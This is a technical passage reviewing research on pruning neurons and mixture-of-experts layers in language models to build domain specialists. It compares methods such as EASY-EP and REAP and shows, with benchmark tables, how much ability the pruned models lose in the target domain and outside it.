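Siam and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion about task-specific neurons. Their scored pruning beat random pruning at every sparsity they tried, in mathematics and code versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion weights. They made this comparison before fine-tuning, when scored pruning also beat random pruning in Llama, so the two studies don't conflict on this point.

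Their fine-tuning recovered less than Michaud and colleagues' did. After cutting 35% of the feed-forward neurons, they trained LoRA adapters on the target task for two passes through about 7,000 examples, which won back roughly half of the loss:

| Qwen2.5 model | Before pruning | After pruning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 94.5% | 57.9% | 73.8% |
| Mathematics, 1.5B | 84.0% | 22.4% | 51.3% |
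| Code, 7B | 85.4% | 43.3% | 68.3% |
| Code, 1.5B | 62.8% | 6.7% | 31.1% |

These scores measure whether a model solves whole problems, while the Llama experiment measured next-token loss. The layer-dropping studies found that a model can return to its original average loss and still fail at long answers.

The stronger evidence for specialised neurons comes from off-domain tests. Siam and colleagues gave the pruned models 200 reading-comprehension questions and 200 conversational prompts, and measured how close in meaning their answers were to the unpruned model's. In the reverse test, which made mathematics or coding collapse, the off-domain answers stayed relatively stable. Deleting the lowest-scoring neurons, as a developer who wanted a specialist model would, damaged the off-domain answers more than either random pruning or the reverse test did.

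So some neurons in these models serve mathematics or code much more than conversation. That can be true even if most of the ability is spread across many neurons, because random pruning at 10% leaves about 90% of any small critical group in place, while the reverse test deletes the whole group. The Qwen models had also received specialist training, which may have sharpened the division. Similarity to the original answer is a loose measure, since a fluent wrong answer can score well.

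### What happened outside the target domain

Michaud and colleagues did not test the narrowed digit classifiers on odd digits or measure the Python model's loss on ordinary prose, and they write that their paper would be more complete with such tests. The parity networks are therefore their only evidence that narrowing removes an unwanted skill. Measuring the Python model's loss on prose would have required some non-Python text but no further training.

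*Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to prune a model for a chosen language, domain and task while limiting the loss of general ability. The method scores each neuron by how much a layer's output changes without it, and deletes a neuron only if it matters little for all three. With 25% of Llama3-8B removed and no retraining, the average over four domain tests fell from 59.8 to 53.2, and the average over three general English tests fell from 64.1 to 51.4. Much of the general loss came from grade-school mathematics, where the score fell from 58.3 to 37.0, while the MMLU score fell from 63.1 to 54.7. In Llama3-70B, the domain average fell by 8% and the general average by 23%.

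Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026) ran the closest match to the Llama experiment in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*. They scored attention heads and feed-forward neurons with a variant of the attribution score that takes the absolute value of each weight's g × w before summing, so that positive and negative terms don't cancel. They computed the scores on 32 examples of either grade-school mathematics or text from books, then removed the same share of heads and neurons from every layer of a Llama model. The table shows the results before recovery training. The knowledge score combines MMLU with school science questions.

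| Share removed | Text used for scoring | Mathematics | Knowledge | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 54.5% | 76.4% |
| 10% | Mathematics | 70.8% | 51.1% | 70.9% |
| 10% | Books | 18.7% | 50.5% | 70.2% |
| 30% | Mathematics | 50.6% | 39.9% | 54.6% |
| 30% | Books | 4.2% | 36.8% | 53.2% |
| 50% | Mathematics | 19.6% | 29.5% | 30.9% |
| 50% | Books | 1.5% | 28.3% | 28.1% |

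Pruning for mathematics removed no more general knowledge than pruning with book text. In both cases, the loss depended almost entirely on how much of the model was removed. After correction for guessing, removing 30% of the model's parts eliminated about half of its general knowledge and 30% of its mathematical ability. Removing 50% eliminated about 85% of its general knowledge and 73% of its mathematical ability. The large loss outside mathematics looks like general damage that also affected mathematics.

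How much mathematical ability survived pruning depended heavily on the text used to score the parts. When the researchers scored them on books, removing 10% of the parts cut the mathematics score from 72.3% to 18.7%, while knowledge and instruction-following hardly suffered. Parts that mattered little for books must have mattered a great deal for mathematics, which fits the Qwen results better than the idea that every skill is spread evenly. Part of the gap may arise because the mathematics examples used for scoring came from the same benchmark as the test and shared its answer format. The researchers also didn't compare against random pruning, so it is unclear whether scoring on mathematics is much better than chance or scoring on books is much worse.

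Pruning also damaged the model's ability to produce an answer at all. At 50% sparsity, 27% of the mathematics answers were repetitive or broken text, up from 0.3% before pruning. Asked for the age of a character in a word problem, one pruned model wrote a long chain of "+ 3" and concluded that he was 9, while the unpruned model correctly answered 32. Salim and colleagues conclude that lower scores overstate how much knowledge or reasoning was lost, which would apply to off-domain scores as well.

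Their recovery training changed little. They trained the pruned model to imitate a larger Google model, Gemma 3 12B, on 1.5 million tokens. With 30% of the parts removed, training on mathematics raised the mathematics score from 50.6% to 51.8% and lowered the knowledge score from 39.9% to 39.6%. This was far less training than Michaud and colleagues gave Llama, and the learning rate was very low, so it is a weak test of whether either ability can return.

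*ShortOPD* (2026) retrained a compressed version of Qwen3-4B on a mixture of domains, then repeated the training with one domain left out and the number of prompts and training steps unchanged. Without code in the mixture, the model solved only 0.61% of the Python problems in HumanEval and 2.33% of those in MBPP. Training on the other domains did not restore coding ability, so a developer who retrains only on the target domain may well end up with a model that scores near zero in other domains. The experiment doesn't show how much code the training data would need to restore the skill.

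## Keeping half of DeepSeek-R1's experts for one domain

A mixture-of-experts model is already divided into parts, called experts. If its router sends mathematics to one group of experts and code to another, a developer can record which experts it uses for mathematics, keep those and delete the rest. Dong and colleagues tried this on DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes long chains of reasoning before it answers, using a method they call EASY-EP. They also tested each pruned model on the other subjects, which few of the studies described so far did.

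### How the method ranks experts

In each layer, expert i gets the score

I_i = Σ_t g_it × ‖e_it‖ × (1 − cos(h_t, h′_t)),

where the sum runs over every token t in the calibration text. The gate value g_it is the proportion that the router assigns to the expert on that token, or zero if the router did not choose it. ‖e_it‖ is the length of the expert's output, and h_t and h′_t are the token's list of numbers before and after the layer adds the experts' outputs.

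The first two factors limit how much an expert can change the token. The layer multiplies each expert's output by its gate value and adds the results, and the length of a sum cannot exceed the sum of the lengths. An expert with a large gate value but a tiny output therefore contributes little. The limit ignores direction, so two experts whose outputs cancel out can both score high.

The third factor gives more weight to tokens that the experts change a lot. On some tokens the experts barely change the list (the versions before and after are more than 99% similar), so it hardly matters which experts ran.

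In an invented example, a layer has three experts and runs two of them on each token. Experts A and B produce outputs of length 5, and expert C produces outputs of length 1. The table gives the gate values on three tokens, with each token's weight in brackets.

| Expert | Token 1 (0.01) | Token 2 (0.01) | Token 3 (0.30) | Times chosen | Sum of gate values | EASY-EP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
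| A | 0.8 | 0.8 | – | 2 | 1.6 | 0.080 |
| B | – | – | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.600 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 | 1.0 | 0.184 |

A developer with room for one expert would keep C by counting how often the router chose it, A by adding up gate values, and B by EASY-EP. (REAP, the score of Lasby and colleagues, averages the first two factors over the tokens an expert handles and leaves out the third.)

The extra factors made a large difference in R1. With 64 of the 256 experts in each layer kept, R1 scored 2.67% on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest and zero on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, when experts were ranked by gate value alone. Adding output length to the ranking raised these results to 65.33% and 27.54%. Adding token weights instead gave 70.00% and 19.76%, and the full ranking score gave 72.81% and 42.51%.

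EASY-EP keeps the same number of experts in every layer. Dong and colleagues also tried ranking all the experts in the model together, so that some layers could keep more than others. With half the experts removed, this ranking left the AIME score unchanged but cut the LiveCodeBench score from 61.11% to 44.31%.

Ranking all the experts takes one run through the calibration text. Testing every possible set of 128 experts would take more than 10^75 evaluations per layer, and even a greedy search would take about 25,000.

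### Twenty-five examples are enough to rank them

For each domain, Dong and colleagues drew 25 questions at random from one dataset and had the unpruned R1 answer them. These questions and answers formed the calibration set. The datasets were the 2023 AIME for mathematics, LiveCodeBench for code and GPQA-Main for science. The science model was tested on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA-Main, so a few calibration questions may have reappeared in the test. This overlap matters less than it would in training, since the calibration set is used only to rank experts.

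To see how many examples the ranking needs, they ranked the experts by average gate value on samples of one to 100 coding examples and compared the top 128. Five examples identified over 90% of the top experts, and 25 identified 99%. Lists from four mathematics contests agreed with one another on more than 84% of experts, while two random halves of a layer would agree on 50%.

A ranking can be stable and still be a poor guide to which experts to keep. The 90% and 99% figures come from gate values, the same score that left R1 almost useless with 64 experts. For EASY-EP's own score, the researchers report that the lists from 10 and 25 examples agreed on 93% of experts. Test scores were lower when pruning used a single example and rose quickly with more examples.

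The kind of text mattered far more than the amount. Dong and colleagues kept half the experts each time and changed only the calibration text:

| Calibration text | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and R1's full answers | 79.17 | 61.11 | 70.12 |
| R1's full answers only | 77.33 | 59.28 | 70.10 |
| Questions and correct answers | 75.33 | 53.89 | 67.98 |
| Questions only | 66.00 | 50.90 | 70.81 |
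| Pre-training text from the domain | 29.33 | 38.32 | 66.16 |
| General web text | 0.00 | 0.00 | 28.92 |

When general web text was used to choose which half of R1's experts to keep, the pruned model solved no mathematics or coding problems and scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing on GPQA. Choosing experts with ordinary mathematical documents preserved less than half of the AIME score. R1 evidently uses different experts to solve mathematics problems than to read about mathematics, so a "mathematics expert" in this method is one that R1 uses to answer mathematics questions.

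### Scores inside the chosen domain

Dong and colleagues first tested the pruned models on six benchmarks: three mathematics contests, LiveCodeBench, GPQA and AgentBench-OS, in which the model carries out tasks in an operating system. They pruned separately for each domain and compared EASY-EP with three simpler ways of choosing experts. The table gives results for four of the benchmarks and the average of all six, in per cent.

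| Experts kept per layer | Method | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | AgentBench-OS | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | Unpruned | 78.00 | 63.32 | 70.91 | 40.51 | 60.57 |
| 128 | Random | 8.33 | 20.96 | 41.41 | 7.64 | 14.72 |
| 128 | How often chosen | 19.33 | 16.17 | 60.01 | 29.16 | 24.22 |
| 128 | Sum of gate values | 69.33 | 46.71 | 62.63 | 31.94 | 51.10 |
| 128 | EASY-EP | 80.67 | 61.11 | 70.12 | 37.92 | 60.80 |
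| 64 | Random | 0.00 | 0.00 | 26.09 | 0.00 | 4.35 |
| 64 | How often chosen | 0.00 | 0.00 | 17.68 | 2.78 | 3.41 |
| 64 | Sum of gate values | 2.67 | 0.00 | 20.20 | 0.69 | 4.59 |
| 64 | EASY-EP | 72.67 | 42.51 | 67.47 | 27.26 | 50.20 |

R1 did as well in the chosen domain with half its experts as with all of them. Random pruning was disastrous, unlike in Llama, where randomly chosen neurons caught up with scored ones after retraining. One reason is that R1 runs eight experts per layer on each token, and deleting half the experts at random leaves all eight in a given layer for fewer than one token in 250. According to *Is Retraining-Free Enough?* (2026), the most common outcome after expert pruning is that some of a token's chosen experts survive and substitutes replace the others. With random pruning, substitutes would make up about half of every layer's mixture.

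Dong and colleagues suggest that the small gains over the full model come from removing irrelevant experts, but noise is a simpler explanation. The AIME has 30 problems, so a gain of 2.67 percentage points is less than one more problem solved per attempt.

A later version of the work adds exams in medicine and finance and runs each mathematics contest 32 times instead of five. Over these eight tests, the full model averages 67.20, the model with 128 experts 66.55, and the model with 64 experts 45.22. Cutting to 64 experts lowers the average by a third here, compared with a sixth on the original six tests, so scores on the two new exams must have fallen much more than those in mathematics.

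Dong and colleagues report that the half-size model has 2.99 times the throughput of the full model "under the same memory budget". The full model needs two servers and the pruned one fits on one, so they doubled the pruned model's output for the comparison. One server running the pruned model therefore produced about 1.5 times as much text as two servers running the full one.

Independent results support the finding for code and mathematics. *OMP-MoE* (2026) ran EASY-EP for comparison on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an MoE model from Alibaba. With half its experts deleted after calibration on mathematics, the model solved 88.8% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K, compared with 89.1% for the full model. With code calibration, it solved 87.2% of HumanEval, down from 93.3%. The comparison did not include tests outside the calibration domain.

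Smaller MoE models may not tolerate this much pruning. *Less is MoE* (2026) removed half of Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B in several ways, all calibrated on GSM8K. With a method that scored and deleted whole experts, the pruned model got only 18.0% on GSM8K itself and 5.8% on coding tests. The low coding score is little evidence of specialization, because the model also failed at math, the domain it was meant to keep.

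### Scores outside it

Dong and colleagues took the models they had pruned to 128 experts for mathematics, code or science and tested each one on the other domains. The medical questions come from USMLE, the American medical licensing exam. The last two rows are from the earlier table. One is a model whose experts they chose for mathematics, code, science and agent tasks together, by averaging the normalised scores, and the other is the random baseline.

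| Experts kept for | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (code) | GPQA (science) | AgentBench-OS (computer tasks) | USMLE (medicine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (unpruned) | 77.08 | 63.32 | 70.91 | 40.51 | 92.66 |
| Mathematics | 79.17 | 46.11 | 46.91 | 3.47 | 46.43 |
| Code | 38.00 | 61.11 | 39.90 | 15.97 | 41.79 |
| Science | 64.64 | 53.59 | 70.12 | 4.17 | 75.88 |
| Four domains together | 80.67 | 58.38 | 70.51 | 34.72 | – |
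| Random half | 8.33 | 20.96 | 41.41 | 7.64 | – |

The next table shows the share of the full model's score that each version kept. For GPQA it also shows the share after correcting for guessing, which for the mathematics model is (46.91 − 25) / (70.91 − 25).

| Experts kept for | Mathematics | Code | Science, raw | Science, corrected | Computer tasks | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 103% | 73% | 66% | 48% | 9% | 50% |
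| Code | 49% | 97% | 56% | 32% | 39% | 45% |
| Science | 84% | 85% | 99% | 98% | 10% | 82% |
| Four domains together | 105% | 92% | 99% | 99% | 86% | – |
| Random half | 11% | 33% | 58% | 36% | 19% | – |

The scores in the medical column also need correcting for guessing. The exam questions have four or five options, depending on the edition of the dataset, so the mathematics model kept between 32% and 36% of R1's measurable medical ability, not 50%.

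A model pruned for mathematics still solves 46% of the programming problems, and one pruned for science solves 54%. Neither is narrow enough to reassure someone worried about misuse. But the mathematics model lost about half of its ability in science, two-thirds in medicine, and nearly all of its ability to carry out tasks on a computer. Models kept more ability in subjects related to the one they were pruned for, as with science and medicine. The three models scored similarly on a finance exam, between 53.0% and 58.2%.

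The mathematics model scores 46.11% on code, more than twice the 20.96% scored by a model that keeps a random half of the experts. Mathematics and code must therefore share more useful experts than they would by chance. The science model also keeps experts that are useful for mathematics, since it scores 64.64% on AIME and the random half scores 8.33%.

On GPQA, however, the code model did no better than a model that kept a random half of the experts, and the mathematics model was only 5.5 points ahead. On AgentBench-OS, the mathematics and science models both did worse than the random half, and only the code model did better, which makes sense since the test involves typing commands.

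The four-domain model shows that these losses were avoidable even with half the experts removed. It has the same 128 experts per layer, yet it keeps 86% of the full model's score on computer tasks and nearly all of its other abilities. The mathematics model could also have kept the experts that serve agent tasks, but calibrating on mathematics led the method to remove them. Specialising brought no gain in DeepSeek-V3-0324, a sister model that does not write long reasoning. Models pruned separately for each domain averaged 54.12% on the eight tests, compared with 54.92% for a single model pruned for all the domains together. Dong and colleagues advise developers with several uses in mind to prune for a mixture of domains.

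AgentBench-OS may exaggerate how much knowledge the pruned models lost. Each task takes several turns and requires commands in a set format, so a model can fail by getting the format wrong even if it knows which command to use. Nobody has checked how the pruned models failed.

*Half the Experts, All the Code* (Jha, 2026) reports a similar trade-off in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer model that also has 256 experts per layer. Jha chose which experts to keep using REAP on calibration text that was 70% code and tool use and 30% general chat. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are sets of Python problems.

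| Experts kept | Perplexity on code | Perplexity on general chat | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.38 | 5.20 | 89.0% | 77.2% |
| 75% | 5.42 | 5.80 | 89.0% | 75.9% |
| 50% | 5.49 | 12.00 | 89.6% | 72.8% |
| 37.5% | 5.89 | 30.99 | 86.0% | 73.3% |
| 25% | 5.45 | 30.92 | 78.7% | 65.9% |

With half the experts kept, perplexity rose by 2.1% on code and by 131% on general chat, even though general chat made up nearly a third of the calibration text. The typical probability the model gave to the correct next token in a chat fell from about 19% to about 8%. But perplexity is the only off-domain measure, and Jha shows that a broken model can score better on it than an intact one. The model with 25% of its experts has lower perplexity on code than the one with 37.5%, but solves fewer problems. The chat figures show a substantial loss, but they can't be converted into shares of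 ability like those for R1.

### Deleting only the experts peculiar to one subject

Dong and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. For each of mathematics, code and science, they listed the 128 experts in each layer with the highest gate values. Then they deleted the experts that appeared on one subject's list but on neither of the others, and kept the rest.

| Experts deleted | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA |
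|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.08 | 63.32 | 70.91 |
| Those only on the mathematics list | 67.33 | 65.27 | 69.19 |
| Those only on the code list | 78.67 | 55.68 | 71.72 |
| Those only on the science list | 79.33 | 61.07 | 59.09 |

The deletions lowered scores by 9.75 points in mathematics, 7.64 in code and 11.82 in science. (The researchers report a code loss of 6.64 points, which does not match their own scores. An earlier version of the paper gives the full model's AIME score as 78.00 and the mathematics loss as 10.67 points.) Scores in the other two subjects changed by at most 2.3 points. Dong and colleagues conclude that domain-specific experts are critical in their own domain and redundant elsewhere.

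The second half of that conclusion has better support than the first. The model lost 13% of its mathematics score, 12% of its code score and, after correction for guessing, 26% of its science score. These losses are real and targeted, but a model that keeps about three-quarters or more of its ability in a subject can hardly have lost the experts critical to that subject.

When the researchers repeated the deletion with EASY-EP's own score instead of gate values, the damage was smaller in two of the three subjects. The AIME score fell to 72.67% (they print the loss as 3.41 points, but their scores give 4.41), LiveCodeBench fell by 1.05 points and GPQA by 12.68. They suspect the damage was smaller because the three lists overlap more under this score, so fewer experts qualify for deletion.

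They don't say how many experts they deleted in either version, and they didn't delete the same number at random for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the 10-point loss would come from removing that many experts of any kind. The unchanged scores in the other subjects suggest that little of it would, but the deletion also protected those subjects by sparing every expert on their lists.

The rule for choosing experts also misses some specialists. The procedure keeps an expert that ranks first for mathematics and 128th for code, because it is on both lists. It removes an expert that ranks 128th for mathematics and 129th for the other two subjects, because that expert counts as specific to mathematics. The top two experts for each of the three subjects did not overlap, so the strongest specialists do differ by subject. Ranking experts by the ratio of their scores, as Pochinkov and Schoots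 did with neurons, would have targeted these specialists more directly.

### Why neither cut deletes a subject

Suppose a layer has eight experts, A to H. Mathematics relies most on A, B, C and D, and code on C, D, E and F. If a developer keeps only the top four for mathematics, C and D remain, so the model retains some of its coding ability. If the developer instead deletes only A and B, the experts used for mathematics but not code, the model can still use C and D for mathematics, and the router selects other experts in place of A and B.

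In real models, the sets of experts deleted for different domains overlap more than chance would predict but are far from identical. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026) pruned smaller MoE models using either general text or grade-school mathematics to choose which experts to delete. When half the experts were deleted, switching the text replaced about a third of the deleted set, compared with half expected by chance. When a quarter were deleted, it replaced 39% to 56%, compared with 75% by chance. Switching the subject changed the selection more than three times as much as drawing a new sample of the same text.

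EASY-EP also leaves much of R1 unpruned. It neither scores nor deletes the shared expert in each expert layer, which runs on every token whatever the router chooses, and it keeps the attention heads. Any coding ability stored in these parts remains when the model is pruned for mathematics.

Dong and colleagues suggest, more specifically, that pruning removes some domain-specific experts but preserves core reasoning experts that every subject uses. Several of their results fit this. The four-domain model kept 95% of the full model's average, which would be hard if each subject needed its own 128 experts. Choosing experts with general web text, which contains little step-by-step problem solving, destroyed the model's ability in both mathematics and code. The expert lists for different subjects also overlap more in the early layers than in the middle and deep ones, as they would if early layers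 did general work.

A finding from Jha also supports this. He ranked experts by the ratio of their contribution on code to their contribution on general text, which favoured coding specialists over experts that contribute heavily to everything. Quality fell as he gave this ratio more weight relative to the size of the contribution. Keeping only the specialists makes a model worse at code because it also needs its general-purpose experts.

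The word "reasoning" is harder to justify. GPQA's science questions take a good deal of reasoning, so if one core of reasoning experts served every subject, the code model should have kept much of R1's science ability. It kept no more than a model with a random half of the experts did. The science model kept 84% of R1's mathematics score, but the mathematics model kept only 48% of its science score. Science questions often involve calculation, so calibrating on them would preserve mathematics, whereas contest mathematics requires no chemistry. Overlap between particular subjects explains these results better than a common core does.

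The shared experts could also be handling the format of the text. All three calibration sets consist of questions followed by R1's long answers, and the tests take the same form. An expert that helps R1 set out a solution or finish a long answer would rank high in all three without doing any reasoning. The calibration results partly support this, because mathematical documents were a much worse guide to which experts to keep than mathematics questions alone, which contain no worked reasoning.

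Deleting the experts that are on all three lists, and comparing the result with a random deletion of the same size, could test this account. If a reasoning core exists, performance in all three subjects should collapse while simple recall survives. Dong and colleagues did not try this. Other researchers disagree on how specialised R1's experts are. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) found that R1's choice of experts follows meaning more closely than in earlier models, while *DBES* (2026) gave R1 the lowest values on its specialisation measures.

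### What further training might restore

Dong and colleagues did no recovery training. In their appendix, they leave it to future work and mention training that would balance ability inside and outside the domain. The off-domain scores therefore come from models tested right after pruning. A model that scores 3.47% on computer tasks may have lost the skill, or it may have lost a few experts it needs to show the skill.

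If R1's knowledge of operating systems survives in the shared experts and attention layers, training on a small amount of agent data should restore most of the 40.51%. Relearning that knowledge from scratch would take far more data, but the mathematics model has enough capacity to do so, since the four-domain model does computer tasks well with the same number of experts.

The limited evidence on training after expert pruning concerns recovering ability in the target domain, which the pruning was meant to preserve. Jha froze the surviving experts and trained the rest of the pruned model to imitate the original, which recovered about half of the coding ability lost in the deepest cuts. He contrasts this with work on machine translation, where such light training was not enough but a short fine-tune of all the weights was. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026) cites another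 study in which a short full fine-tune recovered about a third of the loss.

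## Removing half the experts from Qwen3-Coder and Kimi-K2

Dong and colleagues wanted to turn R1 into a specialist, whereas Lasby and colleagues, most of them at the chip company Cerebras, wanted to halve the memory that large MoE models need without making them perform worse. In October 2025 they reported that they had nearly succeeded on coding for two of the largest open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder (480 billion weights, 160 experts per layer) and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 (about a trillion weights, 384 experts per layer). They used mostly programming text to choose which experts to keep, so their results also show how much that choice hurts performance on other tasks.

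### What one deleted expert costs

Most of the error from deleting an expert is the difference between its contribution and its replacement's, which Lasby and colleagues call the substitution error. If the deleted expert j has gate value g_j and output f_j, and the router promotes expert i in its place, the layer loses g_j f_j and gains g′_i f_i. Expert i had a lower router score than j, so its gate value cannot exceed g_j, and therefore

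‖g_j f_j − g′_i f_i‖ ≤ g_j (‖f_j‖ + ‖f_i‖).

In the four-expert layer from the introduction, deleting A (gate value 0.73) brings in C at 0.38. If A's output has length 3 and C's has length 1, the bound is 0.73 × 4 = 2.92. The actual error ranges from 1.81, if the two outputs point the same way, to 2.57, if they point in opposite directions.

The replacement changes from token to token, which makes ‖f_i‖ awkward to predict. REAP leaves it out and scores each expert by the known part of the bound:

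S_j = average of g_j ‖f_j‖ over the calibration tokens for which the router chose j.

A small gate value shrinks the unknown part too. Lasby and colleagues delete the lowest-scoring quarter or half of the experts in each layer.

EASY-EP adds up the same product (with a weight for each token) instead of averaging it. The difference matters for experts that few tokens reach. Here are two invented experts, scored on 10,000 calibration tokens:

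| Expert | Tokens that reach it | Gate value | Output length | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often used, weak | 1,000 | 0.1 | 2 | 200 | 0.2 |
| Rarely used, strong | 20 | 0.5 | 6 | 60 | 3.0 |

If there is room for only one expert, a developer who sums keeps the first, and one who averages keeps the second. Summing is therefore more likely to delete a rare, specialised ability, but it limits the total damage on the calibration text. If every replacement has an output of length 2, deleting the rare expert causes an error of at most 4.0 on each of 20 tokens, or 80 in total. Deleting the common one causes an error of at most 0.4 on each of 1,000 tokens, or 400 in total. Summing may suit a developer who cares only about the calibration text. Averaging limits the damage to any single token that needed the deleted expert.

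Averaging can protect a rarely used expert only if calibration tokens reach it. An expert that none of them reach has no average, and an average over three tokens is unreliable.

Lasby and colleagues compared their averaged score, REAP, with two scores that grow with use: the number of times the router chooses an expert, and the summed length of the expert's outputs. They did not test a summed version of REAP. In one test they calibrated on general web text, in which code is rare, and removed a quarter of the experts from Qwen3-30B. The pruned model scored 50.8% on coding problems with REAP, against 55.8% before pruning, and solved none with either of the other scores. On ERNIE-4.5-21B and Mixtral-8x7B, all three scores did about equally badly, so averaging does not always preserve a rare skill.

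### Coding survived and recall did not

For the two largest models, the calibration set had 12,228 samples of up to 16,384 tokens each. It included programming questions with answers, examples of calling software functions, and records of an agent fixing bugs in real software. It is unclear from the description whether the set also included web text.

The table gives REAP's results in per cent. The code score is the average of the scores on short Python problems and LiveCodeBench. The next two rows cover bug-fixing in real software and the use of software tools. The rest are multiple-choice tests of general ability, and the calibration set had no data matching them.

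| Test | Qwen3-Coder, unpruned | 25% removed | 50% removed | Kimi-K2, unpruned | 25% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 63.6 | 62.4 | 61.9 | 63.1 | 64.0 | 62.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug-fixing) | 54.0 | 54.0 | 52.2 | 55.4 | 58.0 | 57.6 |
| BFCL (tool use) | 69.0 | 69.8 | 67.4 | 66.6 | 63.5 | 56.4 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.0 | 83.6 | 69.6 | 87.2 | 80.9 | 63.6 |
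| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 64.4 | 63.5 | 54.6 | 71.2 | 67.1 | 47.6 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 82.2 | 82.4 | 77.2 | 87.9 | 85.4 | 66.1 |
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 46.8 | 46.6 | 43.0 | 50.4 | 47.0 | 35.0 |
| HellaSwag (everyday events) | 84.1 | 84.1 | 75.6 | 76.5 | 86.0 | 64.3 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 71.7 | 72.5 | 70.1 | 81.1 | 80.9 | 68.1 |
| BoolQ (questions on a passage) | 90.6 | 90.0 | 87.2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.3 |
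| RTE (inference from a passage) | 75.1 | 75.4 | 76.2 | 78.3 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

Removing half the experts lowered Qwen3-Coder's code score by 1.7 points and Kimi-K2's by 0.7, within the two points that Lasby and colleagues consider near-lossless. They didn't test random pruning, but pruning by how often the router chose each expert provides a weak baseline. Qwen3-Coder scored 1.0% on code when half its experts were removed that way.

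Some settings may have raised the scores of all versions of the models. In the bug-fixing test, Lasby and colleagues restarted the agent up to 20 times if it failed to produce a valid patch, and they applied a repetition penalty throughout.

Scores on general knowledge fell much further. After the usual correction for guessing, Qwen3-Coder lost 26% of its MMLU score, while Kimi-K2 lost 38% of its MMLU score, about half of its ARC-Challenge score and 61% of its OpenBookQA score. Both models did nearly as well as before, or better, on BoolQ and RTE, which supply the passage that contains the answer, so they could still read but recalled fewer facts.

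Part of this loss had already appeared in Kimi-K2 with 25% of its experts removed, but its multiple-choice average fell by only 0.7 points because an odd 9.5-point gain on HellaSwag offset a 6.3-point drop on MMLU.

The score used to choose which experts to remove had a large effect on how much ability remained. With half of Kimi-K2's experts removed, MMLU accuracy was 63.6% under REAP, 32.4% under summed output length and 24.1%, no better than guessing, under the count. On five smaller models, REAP's MMLU accuracy ranged from 2 points below that of summed output length to 6 points above it. Unlike REAP, summed output length ignores gate values, so averaging alone may not explain the gap between the two in Kimi-K2.

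The loss in tool use is different because the calibration data included function calls. Kimi-K2's overall tool score fell by 10 points, and its score on tasks that take several turns of conversation fell from 35.5% to 16.4%. Qwen3-Coder did better. In simulated customer service, where the model talks to a user and operates a company's systems, it scored 63.2% on retail tasks with half its experts (64.3% before pruning) and 47.1% on telecom tasks (50.0% before).

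A developer who only wants to save memory can instead store each weight in fewer bits. Qwen3-30B with 4-bit weights took up a quarter of its original space and scored 80.5% on short Python problems. With half its experts removed and 16-bit weights, it took up twice as much space as the 4-bit version and scored 78.0%. Pruning became worthwhile when the model had to be smaller than the 4-bit version. The full model with 2-bit weights scored 28.6%, while a model of the same size with 4-bit weights and half the experts scored 77.6%.

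### The same models calibrated on code and on web text

The large-model results don't show how much of the lost knowledge is due to calibrating on code and how much to removing half the experts. Lasby and colleagues pruned three smaller models both ways, using 1,024 samples of 2,048 tokens, and the comparison helps separate the two effects. The table gives the results with half the experts removed, and its multiple-choice column averages the eight general tests above.

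| Model | Code: unpruned | Code: calibrated on code | Code: calibrated on web text | Multiple choice: unpruned | Multiple choice: calibrated on code | Multiple choice: calibrated on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 52.3 | 44.1 | 0.8 | 72.1 | 57.6 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 55.8 | 54.1 | 21.7 | 72.1 | 50.3 | 58.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 29.6 | 16.5 | 7.1 | 73.6 | 67.3 | 68.0 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 52.2 | 47.2 | – | 73.8 | 68.9 | – |
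| GLM-4.5-Air | 58.0 | 51.5 | – | 74.7 | 55.4 | – |

Calibrating on web text severely damaged coding ability, as it did in R1. Calibrating on code did far less extra harm to general ability. In ERNIE and Mixtral, the two calibrations gave almost the same multiple-choice average. In Qwen3-30B, the loss was 21.8 points with code calibration and 14.1 with web text, so the choice of text accounts for about a third of the larger loss and removing experts accounts for the rest. Code calibration probably does less harm partly because programming questions and answers contain plenty of ordinary English, while web text contains little code.

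Lasby and colleagues also tested mathematics and creative writing, but for those tests they calibrated on mathematics and stories respectively. The good results (87.7% on GSM8K for the half-size Qwen3-30B, compared with 90.3% before pruning) therefore don't show how well a code-calibrated model does in either subject. They report that calibrating on a mixture of code, mathematics and stories gave lower scores than calibrating on data that matched the test, even when the mixture had three times as many samples.

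Their appendix describes one model, Kimi-Linear-48B, whose calibration mixture included several languages and general chat. With 30% of its experts removed, it lost about a point on each of two mathematics tests and 3.4 points on questions that require searching long documents. None of the reported tests is in a language other than English.

They evaluated every model straight after pruning, with no further training, so their results don't show whether Kimi-K2 could recover its lost facts.

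### Better selection does not remove the trade-off

REAP scores each expert separately, so it can't tell when two experts cancel each other out. *OMP-MoE* chooses them as a group. For every calibration token it multiplies each expert's output by its gate value to get a contribution, V_e. The layer's output is the sum of all the contributions. Starting from nothing, the method adds one expert at a time, always the one with the largest gain,

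Δ_e = 2⟨R, V_e⟩ − ‖V_e‖²,

where R is the part of the layer's output that is still missing and ⟨R, V_e⟩ is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

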